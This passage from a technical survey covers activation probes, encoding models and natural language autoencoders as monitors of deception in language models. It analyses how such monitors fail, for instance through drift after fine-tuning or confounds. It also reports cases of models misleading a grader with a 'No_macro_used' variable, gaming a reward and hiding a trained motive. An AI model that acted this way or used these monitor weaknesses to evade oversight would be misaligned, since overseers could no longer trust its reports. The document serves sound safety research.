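3. If the activations contained no information about the bit, the AUROC would be about 0.5. A score near 0 means that the probe separates the two values almost perfectly but in the wrong order.
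4. Adding conversations with rivals to the training set, labelled with the true bit, makes the two labels disagree. A probe that follows the prescribed answer no longer fits the data. A probe trained on this mixture reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the same held-out activations in all three runs.

Jayabahu uses the term "perfect aliasing" when two labels agree on every example in the training data. Reversing the first probe's scores would not solve the problem, because the reversed probe would be right about rivals and wrong about allies.

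The mixed training set had about 700 conversations and the allies-only set about 350. Jayabahu did not compare sets of equal size, so the result shows that a linear probe can still recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The probe may also be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version of the game, an instructed model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on the mixture stayed at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying, but no model deceived rivals reliably in that version.

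Training only on allies doesn't always produce a reversed probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes trained on their conversations with allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. Jayabahu also doesn't claim that aliasing explains the below-chance scores in other studies. It might explain the score of 0.31 that Moustafa and colleagues found on questions with a harmful purpose, but researchers would have to test that probe against other labels to find out.

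The common method of training probes on honest and deceptive instructions has a similar problem. Its label records which instruction the model received, while the operator wants to know whether the model lied. With equally many instructions of each kind, the two labels agree on a share of examples equal to

½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. If the model never lies when told to be honest and lies 90% of the time when told to deceive, the labels agree on 95% of examples. A probe that detects only the instruction would then look like a good lie detector. Jayabahu found that such probes could still tell the instructions apart on responses that did not state the bit at all, where there was no lie to detect.

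#### Retraining can create a false difference

Researchers who compare several prompts or versions of a model often train a new probe for each, which can make differences between the probes look like changes in the model. Jayabahu trained a separate probe for each of 14 wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals, all given to the same Llama 3.1 8B model. The AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single fixed probe, trained on another wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14.

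On one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, though both were perfectly accurate on held-out conversations with allies. Most of the apparent difference between wordings therefore came from the probes. Each new probe can learn to detect a different property, which is similar to the problem with training one decoder per person.

A fixed probe can be the worse choice. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on the stated bit to the harder game, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on one model, while new probes reached 1.000. He recommends reporting both results.

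### When the probe does the work

A sufficiently flexible probe can learn a task that the language model never performed. Ivanova and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which probes decoded a property the researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs. They also explain that a probe with unlimited flexibility can't show where a model computes something, because each layer works from the output of the one before. Anything a probe can decode from a later layer can therefore also be decoded from an earlier one, though perhaps with great difficulty.

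Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label. Every occurrence of "table" might get label 3 and every occurrence of "run" label 7, in both the training and test data. These labels carry no grammatical information, but a probe can still predict them by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

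*Probes and Validity*, a set of notes on the method, defines the selectivity gap as the score on the real task minus the score on a control task with random labels. Suppose a neural-network probe is 97% accurate on parts of speech and 92% accurate on the random labels, while a linear probe gets 95% and 70%. The linear probe's 25-point gap is better evidence about the language model than the neural-network probe's 5-point gap, even though the linear probe is less accurate on parts of speech.

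To make a control task for a lie detector, a developer could give each question a random label and reuse it whenever the question recurs. A high score would show that the probe can memorize questions, and the probe may have done so on the real task if the model lied more often on some questions than on others. Using only new questions in the test set prevents this. But a control task does not detect confounds. In the card game, a simple probe that recognizes "no" could have a large selectivity gap without detecting lies.

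Conditional probing measures what the activations add to information the developer already has. The developer trains one probe on a baseline, such as the answer's length and wording, and a second on the baseline and the activation together. The result is the difference between their losses on held-out data:

gain = loss(baseline) − loss(baseline and activation)

Suppose a probe on the activation alone has a logistic loss of 0.38, well below the 0.69 from guessing. If a baseline that uses only the text has a loss of 0.40, and a model that uses both the text and the activation has a loss of 0.35, then adding the activation to the text lowers the loss by only 0.05.

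Snoek and colleagues warn against simply adding confounds to a decoder's inputs, because accuracy usually rises and it's unclear which input was responsible. Conditional probing avoids this problem by comparing a probe trained on the confounds alone with one that also receives the language model's activations. But if the confounds completely determine the label, as the answer word does in the card game, adding the activations can't improve the prediction, whatever the language model represents.

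### When the model changes after training

A valid probe can stop working when further training changes the activations it reads. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, even though nobody was training the models to evade the probes.

The information was still there. Dingeto took pairs of activations that two versions of a model computed for the same input and fitted an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

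h_old ≈ A h_new + d

This requires no labels, because the map only has to match one set of activations to the other. Applying the old probe to the mapped activations restored its performance in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the loss, so the drift also stretched or skewed them. The repair adds almost nothing to the cost of running a linear probe, since

w·(A h_new + d) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_new + (w·d + b)

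and the operator can simply replace the old weights w with Aᵀw and adjust the constant.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested fixed probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a quantized model did so in 54%.

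The damage also depended on the concept. The table gives Duan's results over all updates.

| What the probe detects | Original AUROC (median) | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share caught at a 1% false positive rate | Cases where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
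| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Unsafe requests, as opposed to safe ones that resemble them | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

The AUROC of the probe for high-stakes situations fell by only 0.014, but its detection rate at the strict threshold fell by almost 12 percentage points. An operator who checked only the AUROC after an update could miss a serious drop in detection.

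New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so Duan also attributes the failures to drift. In a separate test of repairs, realignment without labels fixed all 111 cases that needed it.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests a way to make probes more robust before a model is fine-tuned. Its "anchored" probes use how an activation relates to the activations of a fixed set of reference examples, because that relation may change less than the activation itself. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on refusing requests, ordinary probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), while probes anchored across several layers lost less than 5 on average.

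Neither method helps if the information becomes unreadable. Dingeto trained the small model Pythia-160M with an extra objective that kept 64 chosen words easy to decode from its activations. He then fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps without that objective and trained new probes along the way. Their AUROC fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.79–0.81, close to the level of a model that had never had the objective. Drift can't explain this drop, because each probe was new. If a new probe succeeds where the old one fails, the activations have moved. If the new probe also fails, that kind of probe can no longer read the information.

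Even if realignment succeeds on ordinary text, the probe may no longer detect rare misconduct. If the text used to fit the map contains no deception, the map may miss a change that affects only deceptive statements. An operator still needs some labelled examples to test the repaired probe.

### A checklist for accepting a probe

1. List every property that matches the label in the training data, such as the answer word, the instruction, the length or the source. For each one, add examples in which it disagrees with the label. If that is impossible, describe the probe as detecting either property.
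2. Train a baseline on the text and the listed properties alone. Accept the probe only if adding the activations improves the held-out result.
3. Train the same kind of probe on random labels attached to recurring questions or templates. If it scores well, choose a simpler probe or remove the repeated material from the test set.
4. Test the probe on new topics, templates and kinds of misconduct, at the false positive rate planned for deployment. Fit any correction for confounds on the training data only.
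5. If a score is well below 0.5, do not reverse the probe or conclude that the model is hiding something. Test the same scores against the other properties on the list.
6. When comparing prompts or models, report the results of one fixed probe alongside those of retrained probes.
7. Save the test set and a collection of ordinary text with its activations. After each fine-tuning, repeat the test, realign the probe if it has become worse, and test it again. If it still fails, train a new one.

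## How encoding models go wrong

An encoding model can control for confounds that would distort a probe's results, but its own results are easy to misread. A concept can matter a great deal even if it explains almost none of the variance. If it explains a lot, it may be a proxy for something the researcher left out or described in the wrong terms. When researchers run an encoding model backwards to work out which concepts produced an activation, the answer partly depends on their own choices.

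### Concepts that matter but explain little

Take again the activation of 4,096 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, in which lying raises one number by 3. A probe detects the lies with an AUROC of 0.98. If half the statements are lies, the difference between the classes adds ½ × ½ × 3² = 2.25 to the total variance, and everything else adds 4,096. Lying therefore explains only

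2.25 / 4,098.25 ≈ 0.055%

of the variance. A researcher who ranked concepts by variance explained would probably discard it.

A concept that is harder to detect can rank much higher. Suppose half the statements have a formal tone, which raises another of the numbers by 10, and that number has a standard deviation of 10. A probe for formality has an AUROC of only 0.76, but formality explains eleven times as much variance as lying. Rare misconduct ranks lower still. If only 1% of the statements are lies, lying explains about 0.002% of the variance, while the lying probe's AUROC stays the same.

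Such a small effect is also hard to measure. With about 1,800 labelled statements, half of them lies, an encoding model without a penalty would predict held-out activations no better than a model that ignored the label. Errors in estimating 4,096 averages for each class would cancel the benefit of knowing the label. A probe built from the same averages would still have an AUROC of about 0.93. A near-zero or negative variance share is therefore no evidence that the activations lack the concept.

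Before dropping a concept that matters for safety, a researcher should train a probe for it. Measuring how much variance the concept explains along a single direction also helps. In the example, lying explains 69% of the variance in the one number it affects.

An encoding model can work as an alarm for lying even if lying explains little of the variance in the activations. Its predictions with and without lying differ in only one number, so the other 4,095 cancel when the operator compares the two. Anomaly detection with Mahalanobis distance misses these lies because those numbers don't cancel. But a researcher who uses variance explained to choose which concepts the alarm covers may leave lying out.

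Experiments with small networks suggest this danger is real. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network to report two features of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs added up to an odd number. The network learned both perfectly. Yet *Representation biases*, a follow-up paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one only about 5%.

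The network used both features. Pushing the activations along the direction for one feature reversed the network's answers about that feature and did not change its answers about the other, unless the push was extremely large. The hard feature even needed a smaller push than the other one.

Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps, and an encoding model that contains only the final answer misses the variance due to those steps. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and gave the encoding model every combination of the inputs behind it. A label for deception may have the same problem, since it depends on the truth, the user's beliefs and the model's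 goal. Adding these as separate features could explain variance that the single label misses.

Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half. This is partly arithmetic, because the same shift in activations produces only 36% as much variance when the feature is present in 10% of examples as when it is present in half. In transformers, features that the model output earlier generally explained more variance, as did features with more possible answers.

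The bias towards easy features has exceptions. One type of image network gave more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some training settings slightly favoured the hard feature. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias with a fixed formula. Deception is probably complex and rare in training data, so we would expect it to get a small share of the variance, but the experiments used artificial tasks and did not test deception.

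The bias also affects other common analyses. Researchers often simplify activations by keeping only their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. In the network with two features, the top two components separated the inputs by the easy feature and revealed almost nothing about the hard one. An operator who compresses activations this way before building a monitor may discard information about the concept the monitor is meant to detect.

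### Features missing from the table

An encoding model can attribute variance in activations only to the features in its table. Suppose one number in the activation is 4 for long answers and 0 for short ones, and lying has no effect on it. Half the answers in the training data are lies, and 90% of the lies and 10% of the honest answers are long. With lying as its only feature, the encoding model predicts 3.6 for a lie and 0.4 for an honest answer, and lying appears to explain 64% of the number's variance. An alarm based on these predictions would flag long honest answers and miss short lies. Adding length to the table would reduce the estimated effect of lying to zero.

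*Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* describes a similar problem in brain research. A common way of matching language features to the slow fMRI signal makes slowly changing features, such as the topic of a discourse, correlate strongly with the rate at which words arrive. A researcher may then conclude that a brain region processes discourse when it responds only to word rate. The model still predicts the region's activity well, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the mistake.

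A researcher can look for missing features by subtracting the predictions from the observed activations and testing whether the remainder varies with length, source or any other property. In the example, the remainder is 3.6 for long honest answers and −0.4 for short ones, so length belongs in the table. The test fails if the missing property always matches the label, as the answer word did in the card game.

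#### Dividing the variance among correlated features

Once both features are in the table, variance partitioning separates what each one explains alone from what either could explain. For two groups of features, A and B:

- unique to A = R²(A and B) − R²(B)
- unique to B = R²(A and B) − R²(A)
- shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A and B)

In the earlier example of topic and lying, the formulas give 3 percentage points unique to lying, 21 unique to topic and 9 shared. Adding up what each feature explains when used alone would count the shared points twice. Lampinen and colleagues avoided double counting by making their features statistically independent, which is rarely possible with real conversations.

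This only partly solves the problem, because the shares still depend on which features are in the table. If topic and length together explain 34.8%, and adding lying raises this to 35%, the unique share of lying falls from 3 points to 0.2 points. The number of shares also grows quickly, from three with two groups of features to 31 with five groups, which take 31 regressions to calculate.

The shared part can even be negative. In the earlier example, the total number of words and the number of words of code together predict a value that tracks the number of words of prose. If prose and code vary independently and by the same amount, the total alone explains 50% of the value's variance and code alone explains none. Together they explain all of it, so the "shared" part is 50 + 0 − 100 = −50%. A negative shared part means that one feature helps by removing irrelevant variation from another, just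 as a probe can use an uninformative number to cancel noise.

The amount of overlap between features is worth checking before fitting the model. Shen and colleagues could predict a word's part of speech from their other word features with 62.8% accuracy, but those features explained only 3% of the variance in the word's depth in the sentence structure. For a deception monitor, the equivalent check is to predict the lying label from all the other features. If they predict it almost perfectly, the label's unique share will be close to zero even if lying strongly affects the activations.

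#### Larger groups of features explain more

A yes-or-no label for lying is a single feature, so a linear encoding model can use it to move its prediction along only one direction, whereas a group of 100 word features can move it along up to 100. When Shen and colleagues compressed their 100 word features to 10, the group kept only about 29% of its contribution. A feature's format also matters. The probabilities of all possible speech sounds at each moment predicted the activations better than a simplified version that marked only one sound.

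Testing on held-out data doesn't remove this advantage, since a larger group of features usually does describe more about the text. The unequal shares of topic and lying, 21 points against 3, might therefore mostly reflect the researcher's more detailed description of topics. A fairer test would compare lying with another yes-or-no feature, such as whether the conversation is about medicine. Otherwise an operator could wrongly conclude that lying hardly affects the activations, when a single column just describes lying poorly.

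### The wrong description can still predict well

An encoding model can succeed even if the system organizes information quite differently from the model's features. A simulation shows this with the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999. The simulated activation for each number is its 17-digit binary form, and the features are its five decimal digits. A linear regression learns from 90% of the numbers to predict the binary digits from the decimal ones.

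For each of the 10,000 remaining numbers, the simulation ranks all 10,000 by how closely their binary forms match the prediction for that number. The correct number ranks above about 70% of the candidates on average, compared with 50% by chance. If the rows of zeros and ones were brain activity, a researcher might conclude that the brain stores decimal digits, although this system contains none.

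The prediction works because the two number systems are related. The first binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 up, so the first decimal digit alone explains about two thirds of that binary digit's variance. The last binary digit shows whether the number is odd, which the last decimal digit determines, but a weighted sum of decimal digits captures only about 3% of its variance. The regression succeeds on average, but it predicts some binary digits well and others hardly at all.

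If the system instead used a letter for each decimal digit, its format would be equivalent to the features, and the prediction would be perfect. A partial fit is therefore a warning sign that the description is wrong, but not proof, because the table may lack some features.

Prediction accuracy cannot always distinguish one set of features from another. One researcher might use two columns, "the statement is false" and "the model was told to lie", while another uses their sum and difference. Every weighted sum of the first pair is also a weighted sum of the second, so without a penalty on the weights the two models make identical predictions. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use Diedrichsen's term "feature fallacy" for the mistake of treating a model's success as evidence for its particular features. They explain that a penalty rules out some of the alternatives but leaves infinitely many.

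Even encoding models with the same features can support different conclusions. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, used one layer of the image-recognition network AlexNet to predict activity in a brain region that responds strongly to faces. They fitted one model with ridge regression and another with a penalty that favoured a few positive weights, and the two predicted held-out data about equally well.

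For each model, Prince and colleagues then disabled the 1% of the layer's units with the largest weights and measured which of 1,000 image categories AlexNet recognized less well. The two patterns of damage had a correlation of only 0.149. With the second model, several of the worst-affected categories, such as trombones, had faces in their pictures. The units that ridge regression weighted most heavily mattered for categories such as container ships. The models' prediction accuracy did not reveal this difference.

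A monitor that uses the wrong description may work until circumstances combine in a new way. For example, an operator might rate deception on a single scale from 0 to 10, while the model represents fabrication and omission separately. The rating would still predict the activations fairly well if most fabrications scored high and most omissions scored low. But the monitor would be wrong about a serious omission with no fabrication, because it would predict the activations of a fabrication from the high rating.

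To guard against this, a researcher should compare several plausible descriptions of deception, because beating a baseline that only counts words would show little about which description is right. The test data should include combinations absent from training, such as the serious omission. If two descriptions still predict equally well, the researcher can change one of the proposed features inside the model and see whether the output changes as expected. A description written in ordinary language needs similar checks, since it can contain false claims and still predict the activation accurately.

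### Running the model backwards

An operator who has an activation and wants to know the concepts might solve the encoding model for those concepts. Neuroscientists call a model used this way an inverted encoding model, and between 2017 and 2019 they argued about how to interpret its results.

Liu, Cable and Gardner (2017), in *Inverted encoding models of human population response conflate noise and neural tuning width*, applied the method to six people who looked at striped patterns in eight orientations. It has three steps:

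1. The researcher defines a set of "channels". Each is an imaginary group of neurons that responds most strongly to one orientation. Liu and colleagues used eight.
2. The researcher calculates how each channel should respond to each picture and uses regression to find the weights W in B = WC, where B contains the voxel signals and C the channel responses.
3. For new brain signals, the researcher solves the equation for the channels: Ĉ = (WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀB.

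When plotted, the recovered channel responses form a curve that peaks at the orientation the person saw. When Liu and colleagues reduced the contrast of the stripes, the curve's half-width grew from 25.6 to 42.0 degrees. Recordings from single neurons show that each neuron responds to the same range of orientations at low contrast as at high contrast, so the wider curve is not evidence that this range grew.

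Liu and colleagues used a simulation to show that the curve could also have widened because the signal became weaker relative to the noise. They kept the simulated neurons' range constant and weakened their responses by 42.2%, the drop they had measured in the brain signal. This change alone reproduced the wider curve. When they removed all the noise, the curve was as wide as the channels they had assumed, regardless of the neurons' real range.

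In their reply, *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018) agreed that the curve can't reveal the properties of single neurons, but said its purpose is to describe the information in a whole population of neurons. They also objected that Liu and colleagues had fitted a separate encoding model at each contrast, so the difference could have come from the fitted models as well as from the brain signals. They recommended fitting one model on neutral or balanced data and using it for every condition.

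Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, argued that the curve doesn't uniquely describe a population either. Take any invertible matrix P and replace the channels C with PC. The regression then finds the weights WP⁻¹, and the predicted brain signals are

(WP⁻¹)(PC) = WC

exactly as before. But the recovered channels change from Ĉ to PĈ. Gardner and Liu simulated neurons that each preferred one orientation and analysed them with channels that had two peaks. With little noise, the recovered curve had two peaks as well. Comparing how well the models fit could not have exposed the error, because both sets of channels explain exactly the same variance.

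In *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*, Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019) accepted the mathematics but objected to the word "arbitrary". They argued that the result is fully determined once the researcher has stated the channels, and that comparisons between conditions can hold when the channels change. In their simulation, neurons responded 1.8 times as strongly in one condition as in the other, and the recovered curve was larger in that condition with either kind of channel. But they conceded that the curve's shape is unreliable when scientists understand the features poorly, as with higher-order cognitive or social functions.

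That concession matters most for monitoring, because deception is much less well understood than the orientation of stripes. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, the first measuring falsehood and the second concealment. One analyst uses these two as channels. Another replaces falsehood with "deception", defined as falsehood plus concealment. Their encoding models fit equally well. For the activation (0.2, 0.9), the first analyst recovers a falsehood of 0.2 and the second a deception of 1.1. If both raise an alarm when their first channel exceeds 1, only the second analyst's alarm goes off.

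A simple check is to repeat the inversion with different channels that fit equally well and see whether the conclusion changes. Another is to simulate data under competing theories and apply the same inverted analysis to the simulated and real data, as *Neural tuning instantiates prior expectations in the human visual system* does with brain signals. If two theories produce the same recovered result, that result can't be used to choose between them.

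Gardner and Liu recommend calculating the probability of each possible stimulus instead of recovering the channels. In their simulation, the probabilities had a single peak at the correct orientation even when the channels had two. A monitor can do the same with a generative classifier, which compares specific possibilities, such as an honest report and a false one that hides a failure. The two analysts predict the same activation for each possibility, so they also reach the same probabilities if they agree on how activations vary around the prediction. Sprague and colleagues caution that this assumption about the noise can strongly affect the result.

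Using recovered scores to compare versions of a language model is especially risky. If the average deception score falls after an update, the language model may be deceiving less often, or its activations may carry the same concept more weakly. Fitting a new encoding model for each version brings back the problem identified in the 2018 reply, because the encoding models then differ as well as the activations. Keeping the old encoding model requires the same realignment and testing as keeping an old probe.

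## Checking written explanations by reconstructing activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text called an explanation, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that text alone. An explanation scores higher when the prediction is closer to the original activation, so researchers need neither labels nor a list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and used it to audit Claude models before release. The explanations led to discoveries, but they also contain many false claims, which the score does little to reveal.

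### How the two models learn

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the monitored model. Its prompt contains an instruction to describe an activation, with the activation inserted in place of a word. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input, and a final linear step converts the reconstructor's last activation into a prediction of the original one.

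The verbalizer is therefore a decoder, and the reconstructor is an encoding model whose hypothesis is the explanation. Training lowers the average squared error

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the explanation, and ĥ(z) is the reconstructor's prediction. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. This is the R² of earlier sections, applied to the reconstructor's predictions.

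Training was unstable when both models started as plain copies, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the descriptions. After this stage, FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for explanations that reduced the reconstruction error, while the reconstructor kept learning by ordinary regression. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

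The loss doesn't require the explanations to be readable. In some early runs without the warm start, they turned into garbled text while the FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from it keep the explanations in English.

An NLA also provides a weaker test than the encoding models in earlier sections, because the verbalizer reads the activation before writing the explanation that has to predict it. A researcher who regresses activations on topic and length, by contrast, chooses those features before seeing the activations. A high FVE shows that much of the activation can be reconstructed from the text, but it doesn't test a hypothesis stated in advance.

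### What auditors found

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, it answered in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian before the first plausible clue in the user's message, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations kept mentioning the language of the coming answer and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They found such examples when they searched the training data.

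In another test, the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this account. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Any probe for lying also has to distinguish activity that causes a false word from activity that results from it.

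A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview looked more like deliberate concealment. The instructions prohibited macros, but the model used one and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true. The written explanations of its activations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although its visible output never mentioned one.

To test whether such content affects behaviour, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a simpler task. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers took explanations that mentioned the reward, changed "reward" to "penalty", and reconstructed activations from both versions. Adding the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations produced more odd answers than adding a random direction. However, the behaviour was fragile,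 and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

NLAs also helped an AI auditor find a hidden motive that Anthropic had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had learned to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes. The auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

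### Measuring unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure this recognition in Opus 4.6 when the model didn't mention it. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response, and another model checked the explanations for signs that Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested. They flagged a transcript if at least one explanation showed such signs.

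Nobody can observe what the model believes about its situation, so the researchers changed the situation in three ways and checked whether the measurement moved as expected:

- They compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. It flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations.
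- They steered the model with the difference between its activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested and for a matched control. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards the test prompt raised measured awareness and steering away lowered it.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were within the noise.

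Anthropic gives rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% on ordinary conversations with Claude. These percentages do not measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. They also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, sampling 50 explanations per transcript would flag about 5% of harmless transcripts, and sampling 500 would flag 39%. Sampling can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the model mentioned suspecting a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long.

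Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object that this state may represent artificial wording or benchmark formatting rather than a belief about being tested, in which case it would respond to the same changes. The realism edits can't settle this, because they remove the formatting and the impression of a test at the same time. The steering result is also weaker than it looks, because the verbalizer may simply have described the direction that the researchers added at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. A better test would use genuine requests that look like exam questions, such as a student's homework, and check whether measured awareness stays low.

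Asking the model a follow-up question such as "Is this a test?" would take less compute, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA. The question might prompt the model to work out something it had not considered while answering, and a deceptive model might lie in reply. The verbalizer receives only one activation and is not rewarded for hiding anything. Both reasons are reasonable, but they also favour a linear probe over a follow-up question.

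### False claims

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how an explanation can have the right subject and the wrong details. In one example, the source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation calls him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. In tests of the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a language model that saw only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

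General claims are more reliable than specific ones. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) report that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims had an accuracy of 64% for the theme, 28% for named entities and 24% for specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They therefore read explanations for recurring themes and confirm anything important by other means.

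If false claims made reconstruction worse, the reconstruction score could be used to detect them. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time. On average, deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Results for individual transcripts were so noisy that the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims.

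None of three studies found that explanations became more truthful as training improved reconstruction, though the studies used different models and judged claims differently. In Anthropic's runs on Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In runs on three smaller open models, Lek and colleagues found that an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on Qwen2.5 7B, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

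Zhang and Turner then asked Claude to fill the warm-start descriptions with false statements. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. This is possibly because Claude still quoted the last word of each snippet correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the last token, reached 0.67. Training does remove text that carries no information. When every warm-start description ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. False statements can survive because, unlike the Carthage sentence, they vary with the activation and so help to predict it.

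### Testing one claim at a time

Dingeto audited Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B by replacing single claims in its explanations with false alternatives and measuring how far the reconstruction score fell. The original explanations scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 specific claims. The share was 4.2% with a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% with 0.10.

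These figures are lower bounds, because the method misses some claims that matter. In a control where a topic was known to be in the activation, a related test recovered it only 28% of the time. If the audit missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would still be under 8%.

The reconstruction score depends mainly on the explanation's gist. Paraphrasing an explanation preserved 89% of the score, while masking the content words preserved only 4%. Probes recovered specific facts from single activations about a third as well as they recovered the general topic. Many of the details may therefore not be in the activation, and in that case a verbalizer that writes about them has to guess.

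The edits need checking too. One language model that Dingeto tried using to rewrite claims often also changed the surrounding text, which made the share of claims that mattered look about seven times larger.

#### Private codes

Dingeto found a different failure in small models trained on template stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation put her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Replacing either "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstructor relied on both false words. Because the explainer and reconstructor learn together, a word can come to signal something about the activation unrelated to its ordinary meaning. Dingeto calls such words private codes, and they appeared in all five standard runs.

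A reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer can expose these codes. When Dingeto substituted one, the share of code words that reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence. Without this check, if changing a claim lowers the score, the claim could be either true or a code.

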